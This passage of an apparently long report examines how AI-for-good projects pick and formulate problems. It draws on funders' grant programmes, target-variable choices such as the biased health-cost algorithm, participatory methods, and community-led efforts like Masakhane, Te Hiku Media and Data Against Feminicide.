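Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, which gives free legal help to people in a California county, is testing AI to take on new clients and produce material in several languages. JustFix, in New York, is exploring tools to help tenants understand their rent records and deal with eviction, and tenants are helping to shape the work. The August Wilson African American Cultural Center in Pittsburgh wants to spend less time on administration and more on artists.

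The Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina helps rural schools claim public money for mental health services, and uses AI for the office work involved. The OpenAI Foundation reports that the institute's partner schools have already doubled their income from Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, and tripled the number of pupils receiving mental health services. Filling in forms faster can sometimes get people treatment, but the foundation had good reason to pick an impressive example, and it does not say how much of the improvement came from AI.

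These plans differ greatly from the submissions to Google in 2018, when 41 per cent of applicants proposed using computer vision, software that interprets images or video. The recipients' freedom to spend the money as they like probably explains only part of the difference. Language models have since made translation and paperwork much easier to automate, and the People-First AI Fund supports legal advisers, theatres and newsrooms, which have little use for satellite images.

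The plans also come from organisations that wanted money from an AI fund, so they do not show what non-profits in general would do with unrestricted grants. Some might hire another adviser or repair the roof. The staff who write an application are well placed to notice problems with their own paperwork, but their clients may care more about a late payment that the organisation cannot release. Unrestricted grants do not give those clients a say in how the money is spent.

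### Grand Challenges in Global Health

The record of AI project funding is too short to show what happens over decades when funders ask mainly for technology, but global health has an older example. In January 2003, Bill Gates announced $200 million from the Gates Foundation for Grand Challenges in Global Health. The idea came from the mathematician David Hilbert, whose 1900 list of unsolved problems influenced mathematics for a century.

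A scientific board chaired by the biologist Harold Varmus asked researchers around the world for suggestions and received more than 1,000. It defined a grand challenge as a specific scientific or technological innovation that would remove a critical barrier to solving an important health problem in poorer countries. In October 2003 the board published 14 grand challenges in the journal Science, including vaccines that need no refrigeration, a way to stop insects from spreading disease, and a staple crop containing a full range of nutrients. By 2005 the programme had awarded 43 grants worth more than $430 million.

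In *Gates's grandest challenge*, an article published in the Lancet that year, the public health historian Anne-Emanuelle Birn criticised the programme for treating health as the product of technical inventions and separating it from people's economic and political circumstances. Birn argued that health had historically improved through social change as well as medicine. Under the programme's definition of a grand challenge, researchers could propose a better vaccine, but not better housing or a fairer distribution of income.

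Gates answered this kind of argument in a speech to the World Health Assembly in May 2005, without naming Birn. He said that eliminating poverty was an important goal, but that the world had eradicated smallpox without doing so and did not have to do so before reducing malaria.

Smallpox is a good example for Gates's argument, although it also gives a little support to Birn's. An effective vaccine had existed since the eighteenth century, yet the disease disappeared only after governments organised health workers to find cases and vaccinate the people around them.

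The best evidence for the programme comes from a 2005 grant to a team led by the biologist Scott O'Neill, which wanted to stop mosquitoes from spreading dengue fever. The team later infected mosquitoes with Wolbachia, a bacterium that makes it harder for them to pass on the virus. A randomised trial in the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta, published in 2021, found that the method reduced dengue by 77 per cent. This result took 16 years, and few people expect poverty to end in that time, so it supports the case for working on technology in the meantime.

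Nobody compared the $430 million in grants with spending the same amount on clean water or local clinics, because the programme was never meant to choose between them. It is therefore unclear whether the money as a whole was well spent. Similarly, Google's reviewers could decide which technology was best for providing legal information, but not whether something other than technology would be better.

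### Gifts from AI companies

AI companies and their founders may soon have much more influence over which problems get money. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expected the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

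So far, the OpenAI Foundation gives away only a small part of what it owns. In August 2026, Vota put the foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion and its planned spending for the year at $1 billion or more, around 0.45 per cent of the stake. Most large American foundations have to pay out 5 per cent a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it is legally a public charity.

Non-profits disagree about whether accepting gifts from the OpenAI Foundation will make them less independent. Much of the argument concerns who controls the foundation. In January 2026 all but one of its board members also sat on the company's board, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Critics doubt that the same people can pursue a charitable mission and maximise the company's profits. Bret Taylor, who chairs the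 board, sees the link as an advantage, because the foundation will have more to give away if the company does well.

Another worry is that recipients will stop criticising the companies that pay them. PICO California, a network of religious and community groups, is evidence against this. It belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that has campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, and the People-First AI Fund still chose it for a $450,000 grant. PICO's director told the Chronicle that the grant placed no limits on advocacy beyond the usual legal ones, and that PICO would stay in the coalition.

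This is only one case, and PICO was already a public critic. A grant is more likely to influence an organisation that has not yet spoken out and decides to stay silent, which outsiders would never notice. OpenAI also subpoenaed several non-profits, including coalition members, for internal messages about their organising and funding. It was looking for links to Elon Musk, who was suing the company. Some of the non-profits saw this as intimidation, and it may have discouraged others from speaking up, whether or not OpenAI intended it to.

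Richard Tofel used to run the business side of the American news organisation ProPublica. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026), he writes that newsrooms don't have to refuse OpenAI's money and should experiment more with AI. But he believes the company gives mainly for marketing and public relations, and warns that it could stop at any time, as Facebook did after years of funding news. He therefore thinks newsrooms should tell readers when an AI company has paid for a tool, and spend more on investigating the AI industry.

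Tofel is less worried about gifts from people who have become rich through AI, since there will be many of them with different motives. But their motives may vary less than Tofel expects. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours causes such as AI safety and global health. Donors with these priorities could do a lot of good, but they probably won't pay much attention to late benefit payments in a rich country.

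Gifts of staff and services are harder than cash to redirect to other uses. In June 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Corps, a $150 million programme that will place 1,000 people trained to use Claude in non-profits for a year. *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that at least 400 host organisations will each get $10,000 and free credits for Claude. *Anthropic is spending $150M to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits* (Constantin, 2026) gives the fellows' pay as $85,000 each. The fellows' pay therefore totals $85 million, compared with about $4 million in cash for 400 hosts.

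For many non-profits this is still a good offer. Varela writes in *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence* that arguably nobody needs free AI tools and expert staff more than they do, since demand for their services is growing while their funding shrinks. Jennifer Blatz runs StriveTogether, an education network that will host two fellows. She told Gamboa that AI is "a tool – not the whole strategy", and hopes the fellows will make its use more consistent across the network. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said the company would evaluate the programme after a year before deciding whether to expand it.

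Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, who studies charitable giving by very rich people, argued that AI companies cannot be responsible for defining their own charitable duties, and that the public should decide what those are.

Claude Corps could affect the choice of problems without anyone at Anthropic trying to influence it. A host that receives a Claude expert will look for work that Claude can do. The advice charity would probably ask its fellow to translate letters before trying to persuade the employment office to handle claims differently. But a fellow who spends a year there would have much more time to learn what clients need than a student team on a three-month grant. One of Lin and colleagues' interviewees wished that researchers would "come to us first" and decide together what to work on. A fellow could work this way if the host and Anthropic accept that the answer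 may not involve Claude.

Organisations can also try to depend less on any single supplier. Fine argues in *AI and Nonprofit Strategic Independence* that non-profits should now build and customise the technology that matters most to their work. Better coding tools have made this much easier, but a small charity may have nobody to maintain the result once its fellow has left.

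## How the chosen problem is turned into a technical task

Suppose the jobseekers and caseworkers vote to tackle late payments, and the employment office secures the funding. A developer can't build a system from the words "benefits arrive late". Someone first has to turn the problem into a technical task, and that task can end up addressing a slightly different problem from the one people voted for, even if everyone involved means well.

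### Five decisions

The developer needs a unit of analysis, which is what each row of the data describes. A family waiting for three payments appears as three moderate delays if each row is a claim, but as one emergency if each row is a household. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that researchers formulate problems in isolation, while a struggling household may face several at once, in health, housing and elsewhere.

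The target variable is what the system learns to predict or detect. The office might choose "claim still open after 14 days", which is easy to find in its records. But the jobseekers probably voted to tackle late payments because of unpaid rent, which the records don't show. A ten-day delay can leave someone without savings unable to pay rent, and this target would miss it.

The available data narrow the task further. If the claims system starts counting when a complete form arrives, it does not record the three weeks someone may have spent struggling with the form. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care. One had worked on a model to find clinic patients at risk of coeliac disease. The model predicted test results well, but the patients with test results were people who had already looked ill to a doctor.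 The team could not tell how well the model would work for everyone else, could not solve this problem and dropped the project.

The measure of success, which the funder may already have fixed in its call for proposals, can favour the wrong improvement. Suppose nine claims take 10 days each and a tenth takes 100, so the average is 19 days. A system that halves the nine short waits brings the average down to 14.5 days. A system that cuts the long wait to 60 days only brings it down to 15, so it looks slightly worse, although the first system does nothing for the person who waits 100 days. One person interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues had built an essay-marking tool and used the most common accuracy measure in the field. The model almost never gave the top mark, and some students submitted dozens of attempts trying to get it.

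Finally, someone decides how the system's results will be used. The employment service in Flanders has used a risk score to contact the people at highest risk first, according to *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (2024). *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* explains that Austria's model put jobseekers with more than a 66 per cent chance of finding at least three months' work within seven months into group A. Those with very poor long-term prospects went into group C. The Austrian service planned to pass group C to outside providers and give most of its own support to the people in between. A jobseeker with poor prospects would therefore be contacted first in Flanders but left outside the main programmes in Austria.

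The action taken on a prediction also determines which errors do harm. In a test on young jobseekers in Vienna, *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* found that the Austrian model tended to place women in the group with good prospects by mistake, which would have deprived them of support.

### How a company changed its question

Developers revisit these decisions during a project and make them in no fixed order. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) follows a project whose target changed repeatedly. One of the two researchers spent six months in 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, called CarCorp in the paper, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

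| What the team looked for | Why it changed or stopped |
|---|---|
| Good leads | Staff disagreed about what made a lead good, and settled on whether a dealer could finance the person |
| The dealer most likely to finance each person | Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had financed |
| People with higher credit scores | CarCorp had scores for only about 10 per cent of leads, as ranges that often overlapped |
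| People with a score above 500 | The model did little better than a coin flip, and the company halted the project |

The cut-off of 500 came from market analysis and word of mouth. The team liked it partly because it left only two categories to sort people into, but many people fell between 476 and 525, a range that could mean either category. The team tried free public data, which did not help. It considered buying better data from a credit agency, but could not find out whether the data would help without paying for it first.

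The unit of analysis changed from a borrower paired with a dealer to a borrower alone. Under the earlier version, CarCorp might have sent someone with a score of 450 to the dealer most willing to lend to such people, but under the later one it might not have sent that person to any dealer. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that the earlier version was simply fairer, because matching people to dealers would have repeated the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, while a cut-off might have made dealers consider people they would otherwise have turned down. The staff did not explicitly debate any of this, and made the changes because of missing data, cost and convenience.

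By the end, a business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another. The original difficulty, deciding what counted as a good lead, was no longer part of the explanation.

This was one commercial project, and the borrowers had no part in choosing its aim, so it can't show directly what happens to an aim that stakeholders have chosen. But the same pressures exist elsewhere. Guerdan and colleagues found that data scientists usually began with the data they had and adjusted the target until it was good enough on several criteria, including cost, simplicity and how well a model could predict it. They were often flexible about whether the target captured what they cared about, but several were much stricter about predictive performance. One required a score of at least 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

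Another interviewee set out to predict complications of diabetes but found heart problems hard to predict, so they switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the blood tests already in the data. The project was meant to demonstrate a new method, and the interviewee would have been more careful in a real clinic. But if a patient group had asked for help with heart disease, this switch would have given them a model that predicted kidney function instead.

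### When cost stood in for need

The best-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers there use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra attention from nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

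The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 per cent of risk scores for its programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those above the cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share rose to 46.5 per cent.

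The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. It did not use race, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including discrimination, distrust of doctors, distance from clinics, and job or childcare demands that make appointments difficult. Because sick people who get little care also cost little, the algorithm gave them low scores.

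An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem, because the algorithm predicted costs as its makers intended. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have almost the same costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the target.

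| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That share was still far below the 46.5 per cent in the simulation, but the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no programme can know in advance.

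The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost reduced this difference by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Both figures come from tests on existing records, so they do not show whether anyone became healthier.

Cost was a defensible choice, because saving money was part of the programme's purpose and insurers record costs carefully. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need, since someone who never sees a doctor may never be diagnosed. All the targets rest on the assumption that the people with the greatest needs benefit most from extra care, which the study did not test.

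### Three targets at the employment office

If the office builds its risk score instead, it has to make the same kind of choice. Suppose it has two counselling places for five jobseekers.

| Jobseeker | Chance of being unemployed after a year, without counselling | The same chance with counselling | Asked for help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80% | 77% | No |
| Bruno | 70% | 65% | No |
| Chen | 50% | 30% | No |
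| Dora | 40% | 25% | Yes |
| Emil | 15% | 13% | Yes |

The target "unemployed after a year" selects Ada and Bruno, "likely to benefit from help" selects Chen and Dora, and "asked for help" selects Dora and Emil. If 100 offices each had the same five people, helping those selected would prevent about 8, 35 and 17 cases of long-term unemployment respectively. The second target prevents the most cases, but it leaves out the two people with the worst prospects. As with the cash payments in Ethiopia, data cannot settle whether that is acceptable.

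In practice, the office can fill in only part of this table. It knows who asked for help and who is still unemployed later, but it can't observe the same person both with and without counselling. Estimating who is likely to benefit therefore requires a trial or a careful comparison of similar people. The Swiss case study in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* suggests that assigning programmes by their estimated effects could significantly reduce both long-term unemployment and the gap between men and women in finding work again.

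*Active labour market policies for the long-term unemployed* (2021) used records of more than 300,000 people, most of them long-term unemployed, to study three kinds of programme and derive simple rules for who should get which. These assignments depend heavily on what the employment office offers. In Austria, Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2024) found that substantial vocational training and employment programmes helped the long-term unemployed most, and short job-search courses helped least.

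"Asked for help" is the easiest target to measure, and using it respects what people say they want. But like health costs, it can understate need, because people ask only if they know that help exists and can explain what they need. The migrants at the Berlin workshop, who struggled with forms in German, might have asked for help less often than they needed it.

Even a target such as "unemployed after a year" involves further choices about what to count. The German model in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* caps unemployment at 24 months, so it treats someone who is out of work for two years the same as someone who is out of work for six. The Austrian short-term target would count a three-month job as a success even if the person then lost it.

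### Drawing the causes first

*Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people who live with a problem should diagram its causes before anyone sets a target. In community-based system dynamics, facilitators teach participants a simple notation, which the group uses to build a shared diagram. An arrow marked plus means that two things rise and fall together, other things being equal, and a minus means that one falls as the other rises. The group can later add quantities and delays and run the diagram as a computer simulation. The method also aims to teach participants to make such diagrams without the facilitators.

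The health-cost proxy is a good small example. This diagram simplifies one in *How AI Can Help System Dynamics (SD)* (Martin, 2025) and adds the arrows that follow from using the score.

| Cause | Effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Spending on care | + |
| Barriers to getting care | Spending on care | − |
| Spending on care | Risk score | + |
| Risk score | Extra help | + |
| Extra help | Illness | − |
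| Extra help | Barriers to getting care | − |

These arrows form two loops. In one, illness raises spending, which raises the score and brings extra help, and the help reduces the illness. This loop has an odd number of minus signs, which makes it balancing, meaning that it counteracts the original change. The designers presumably had something like it in mind. In the other loop, barriers lower spending and therefore the score, so the patient gets no extra help and the barriers remain. This loop has two minus signs, and an even number makes a loop reinforcing, so the disadvantage perpetuates itself.

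Two arrows in the diagram lead to spending. Low spending can mean either that a patient is well or can't get care, so it is a poor target on its own. The arrows are only hypotheses, however. Obermeyer and colleagues measured the gap in spending but not whether extra help lowers barriers to care.

Martin and colleagues think that the algorithm would probably not have been biased if African Americans with experience of the health system had helped to formulate the problem. That is plausible, but the case does not show that the method was necessary. Researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients received less care for the same need, so a developer could have learned this from published research. Outside researchers found the fault by analysing data, and the manufacturer began work on a new target without diagramming the problem.

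### Does the method change the task?

The most direct evidence comes from four monthly video calls held between September 2019 and January 2020 and described in *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues, 2023). The organisers began by asking how accurately diagnostic algorithms detect illness in different racial groups, a question then in the news. During the first call, the participants replaced this question with one about the share of people with an illness who get effective treatment. They also added trust in medical care, which depended on a community's memory of good treatment and of avoidable deaths.

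The new question led to different remedies. In the group's simulation, a campaign that raised screening by 15 per cent increased the share of Black Americans who received treatment by only about 2 per cent, because the algorithm still missed cases and people still had trouble getting treatment. The algorithm also looked more accurate for Black patients than it was, because they were less likely to return after a missed diagnosis and so fewer of its mistakes were discovered. A developer who collected extra data for each group until the algorithm seemed good enough would therefore have stopped too early for Black patients.

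These results depend on assumptions that the organisers and participants built into the model. Only eight people took part besides the three organisers, and just one of them joined every call. The participants came from a conference on data and Black lives, and worked in fields such as education, public health and technology. No comparison group discussed the question without diagrams, and nobody built a diagnostic system with the new target. The calls do show that participants can change the question quickly if the organisers let them.

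More recent work has not filled this gap. *SYMBIOSIS* (Sethi, Martin and Klu, 2025) presents a Google platform on which a language model translates between causal diagrams and ordinary language, so that people can use the diagrams without learning the notation. The paper describes how the platform works but reports no project in which it changed a target. People do need something simpler. Martin quotes an experienced product manager who loved the approach at a workshop in 2019 but found it "way too hard" to use at work.

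Health and food researchers have continued to use the method outside AI. In *Combining community-based system dynamics and design thinking to inform public health intervention*, 30 to 40 people per session mapped how clinics and community groups in a Brooklyn neighbourhood dealt with social needs. *Structures and systems that promote nutrition security and climate adaptation* describes a similar exercise on food in Puerto Rico.

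Related methods have been used in AI projects, but late in the process. In *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*, hospital staff diagrammed what led colleagues to use or ignore a score for patients' risk of returning to hospital. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), participants spent a three-hour workshop annotating a map of an algorithm listed in a public register. In both cases the system already existed, so someone else had chosen its target.

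The method also has practical limits. *A systemic approach to identifying sustainable community-based interventions*, a plan for workshops on teenagers' mental health, warns that the groups are small and that the technical language can put people off. This gives the expert who runs the modelling a lot of influence. For example, if a jobseeker says "I stopped answering their letters", the expert might write "reduced engagement" on the diagram.

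An office without time for this could ask people to check real cases instead. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees worked with vets to define animal diseases in records. They looked for animals that the definition misclassified, revised it and repeated this 20 to 30 times. The employment office could show jobseekers and caseworkers 20 anonymous claims that the new system would flag as late and 20 that it would not, and ask which ones are in the wrong group. They would probably notice a family whose three short delays added up to a missed rent payment.

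## AI projects in which the community chose the problem

In most of the projects described so far, somebody chose a problem before asking the people affected, but in some projects those people chose it themselves. In Africa, people who wanted machine translation for their own languages organised to build it. A Māori radio station wanted transcripts of its recordings, and activists in the Americas wanted help finding news reports of murdered women.

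### Masakhane

Masakhane is an online research community for African languages that began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning school. Of the world's 7,111 living languages, 2,144 are African. Yet Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues (2020) report in their paper *Masakhane* that only five of 2,695 author affiliations at the main conferences on language technology were with African institutions.

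Large translation systems included some African languages, but mainly those with the most data. Speakers of the others lacked suitable keyboards and easy access to computers, so they wrote little online, which left little text to train a system on. Having no translation tools gave them even less reason to write online. In May 2020, Wikipedia had no articles in Luo, which has about 4.2 million speakers. Orife and colleagues add that few people paid for work on African languages because few expected these languages to become accepted as a main means of communication.

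Masakhane had no academic entry requirements. A new member could choose a language, follow a tutorial that ran on Google's free computing service, train a translation model and publish the result. Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) explain in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* that nobody had a fixed role in the work, which consisted of writing texts, translating them, selecting data, training models and judging the output. Someone who joined to get school materials translated might end up training models. A Namibian member held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped a developer get public documents that were hard to find in internal tools.

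Machine translation was the project's purpose from the start, but members chose the languages. For the 2020 paper, 33 members contributed the language pairs they valued most, resulting in 46 baseline models. Twenty-seven of the target languages were in the two lowest categories of a classification by available data, so a developer who chose languages by how much data they had would probably have left these until last.

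The models were trained mostly on religious texts. To test them on other material, 11 members corrected 707 translations of a COVID-19 survey and TED talks, often with help from family and friends. The scores in this table run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the model's wording overlaps with a human version.

| Language | Training examples | Religious texts | COVID-19 survey | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
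| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.9 | not tested | 60.5 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 | not tested |

The last two columns compare the model's output with a corrected version of it, which should raise the scores. A score of 0.3 for Dendi therefore means that the corrector kept almost nothing. Yoruba and Igbo had similar amounts of data and similar scores on religious texts, but very different results on the survey. Nekoto and colleagues explain that the training data mixed Igbo's many dialects, while the person correcting the translations had to pick one. A team without Igbo speakers would have struggled to discover this. But most languages had only one corrector, so some of the difference may come from how strict that person was.

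The community grew from 144 members in February 2020 to more than 400 later that year. Its members had internet access and an interest in machine learning, and they were developers as much as stakeholders. The paper measures what they built and how well it translated, but not whether other speakers used it.

In January 2026 the Masakhane African Languages Hub opened a call for grant applications for work on 50 languages, after a 2025 pilot had drawn 93 applications, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026). A later call, LINGUA Africa, received more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85 per cent of them from Africa, as Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports. LINGUA Africa funded 26 applicants, including the Women Lawyers Association of Malawi, which is working on access to justice for women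 and girls, and a Tanzanian college that is building a dataset for Tanzanian Sign Language.

This growth has changed who chooses the projects. In 2020 a member who wanted a system for Dendi could simply start building one. The 2026 applicants still proposed their own projects, but only about one in 30 were selected, and the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Masakhane helped with evaluation and selection, according to Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab is also a funder. It usually works with data its partners already have, but much of the money this time pays for collecting data that nobody has. Ten of the 26 titles refer to health or clinical work, which may reflect what speakers need, what these funders usually support, or both.

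Some evidence suggests that collecting data is the right use of the money. Issaka (2026) found that a fairly small model, trained on better data for African languages, matched or beat Google Translate in several of them, including Yoruba and Twi. This supports the Masakhane community's original belief that speakers could achieve a lot without a technology company's budget, although the model did not come from a Masakhane project.

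### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media is a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five iwi, or Māori tribes. Elders founded it around 1990 to help revive te reo, the Māori language. It had a large archive of recordings, and transcribing them by hand was slow. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes how Te Hiku Media won money from a New Zealand fund to automate the work and built a transcription tool, kaituhi.nz, with Dragonfly Data Science, a local company.

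The market for Māori language tools was small. New Zealand's 2018 census counted about 186,000 people who could hold a conversation in Māori. Global companies later offered tools for the language, but Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Scoop (2024) that the companies accepted much lower standards of pronunciation and that no proficient speakers helped create the tools.

Te Hiku had the trust of Māori speakers, which the companies lacked. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded themselves reading Māori phrases. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022 that this produced 310 hours of labelled speech in ten days, enough for a first system with 86 per cent accuracy. A later version reached 92 per cent, according to *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post by Lee on the blog of Nvidia, the chip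 company whose software Te Hiku used. If that figure counts words, a transcript still has about one mistake in every 12 or 13 words. That is good enough for searching an archive, but someone would need to correct a transcript before publishing it.

Te Hiku also decided what the recordings could not be used for. Wired reported in 2021 that Te Hiku had refused to sell its data to Lionbridge, an American company, because it wanted Māori to benefit from tools made with Māori speech. Conditions published by RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, are one example of such control. They forbid any reuse of the recordings that the parties have not agreed to, and they require a review of how well the tools handle dialects and names that are no longer in use.

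This control does not cover recordings that other people find online. OpenAI trained Whisper, its 2022 speech model, on more than 1,000 hours of audio labelled as Māori, and Te Hiku's staff objected in a 2023 essay.

The transcription tool led to a bigger project, Papa Reo, which aims to let smaller Indigenous communities make their own speech tools. The government invested $13 million in it, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. The funding covers seven years from 2020, so it is now close to its end. The government has also funded Te Hiku to use its Māori and English transcription for climate research, according to MBIE's *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*.

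Commercial developers have meanwhile become more interested. *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) reports that Google Maps began working with the Māori Language Commission in 2026 on the pronunciation of towns and cities. The involvement of the commission's experts partly answers Jones's complaint. But Google chose to start with place names, which matter to anyone who uses its maps, while Te Hiku started with its elders' recordings.

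### Data Against Feminicide

Feminicide is the killing of women and girls because of their gender. Many governments in the Americas count these killings badly or not at all, so activists keep their own records, mostly by reading the news. One of them, Helena Suárez Val, has recorded cases in Uruguay since 2015. She founded Data Against Feminicide to make this work easier, together with Catherine D'Ignazio, a researcher at MIT, and Silvana Fumega, who then worked on open data in Latin America.

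The researchers began by interviewing activists about how they worked. Many used Google Alerts, a free service that sends links to new web pages containing chosen words. An alert for "woman" and "killed" brings up car crashes, films and repeated reports of the same murder, and the activists have to read them all. Companies have little commercial incentive to build a better filter for volunteers who count murders.

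The activists and researchers designed two tools. One highlights names, places and other details in an article to make it quicker to read. The other collects news stories for a place, estimates how likely each is to describe a feminicide, and emails the likely ones to the group. The activists labelled articles to train the model and tested the results, while the university team wrote the software. The activists still decide which killings to record.

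*Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes later work with groups in the United States that wanted to track particular kinds of killing, including killings of Indigenous women and police killings of Black women. A general model was not good enough, because news reports describe a police shooting very differently from a murder by a husband. The activists therefore changed the target, in the sense used in the last section, and the team worked with them on new data and more specific models.

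The team tested the models on labelled articles and also asked activists whether the articles were relevant to them. For the activists, a better measure would be whether they record more killings or spend fewer hours reading about them. The models cannot find deaths that the press ignored, and the press more often ignores victims who are poor or Indigenous. D'Ignazio's book *Counting Feminicide* (2024) is mostly about the activists' own methods, which existed long before the software.

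All three groups already had a clear job to do, so they didn't need a process to discover that they wanted translations, transcripts or news reports. The jobseekers at the employment office have no organisation, archive or shared task, so somebody would have to help them work out what they want.

### Two tools for the early decisions

Bondi and colleagues propose a way to begin such a conversation, called PACT (Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies). PACT uses the capabilities approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges a policy by what it leaves people free to do and be. A person's capabilities depend on their skills and health, the resources they can get, and their surroundings, so a free bus pass does little for someone who can't walk to the stop.

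Developers who use PACT first ask people, especially the most vulnerable, what they want to be able to do. Then they ask whether any of these capabilities would make others possible. Bondi and colleagues call such capabilities "fertile". Reading is an example, because it helps people find work and deal with officials. Jobseekers might say, without mentioning AI, that they want to be able to pay the rent on time. That is probably fertile too, since it is hard to look for work while facing eviction.

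Bondi and colleagues prefer discussion to a simple vote, because a majority might approve, for example, a polluting factory that would mostly harm the people living next to it. They hope that a well-run discussion will lead to decisions everyone can reasonably accept. If it doesn't, for example because one side wants to protect elephants and the other wants to hunt them, the project may have to end. They want both sides to agree from the start that the community's representatives can end it. They also want participants to be paid or otherwise rewarded, and named as co-authors if they had a significant influence.

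PACT draws on moral philosophy, earlier research on participation and the experience of its designers, three of whom were computer scientists. It has not been tested in the field. The closest thing to a field test is a pair of workshops on tuberculosis that some of the designers had helped run in Mumbai. The workshops revealed needs that AI researchers alone would have missed. The designers list experts, officials, non-profits, companies and researchers as attending, but no patients.

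The Situate AI Guidebook is for public agencies that already have a proposal for an AI system and need to decide whether to pursue it. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues published it in 2024. It is a set of questions for agency managers, developers, frontline workers and community advocates to discuss together, on four subjects:

- the goals of the system and how staff would use it;
- its effects on society and its legality;
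- the data and the limits of the model;
- how the agency would run and oversee it.

At the employment office, the first group of questions would let caseworkers point out a shortage of counselling places before the office spent any money on a risk score.

The guidebook had a more practical origin than PACT. Its designers developed it over several rounds with people from four American public agencies and three advocacy groups, who explained what made such decisions difficult and commented on drafts. Their involvement makes it more likely that agencies will find the questions usable, but it doesn't show that the questions lead to better decisions. The 2024 paper left trials inside agencies to later work. The guidebook is also designed for agencies that already have an AI proposal to consider. An agency can use it to reject the proposal, but would need something like PACT, or a meeting with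 its own clients, to find out what to do instead.

### Deciding not to build

Such refusals are seldom well documented, because there is no system to write about. Outsiders mostly know of cases where somebody objected in public.

In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced a two-week trial of AI summaries at the top of articles. It wanted to help readers who found the articles too difficult. Wikipedia's volunteer editors objected almost at once. They argued that mistakes in the summaries would damage the site's reputation for accuracy, that a single AI text would replace something many editors had agreed on, and that the foundation should have asked them first. 404 Media reported that the foundation paused the trial within days.

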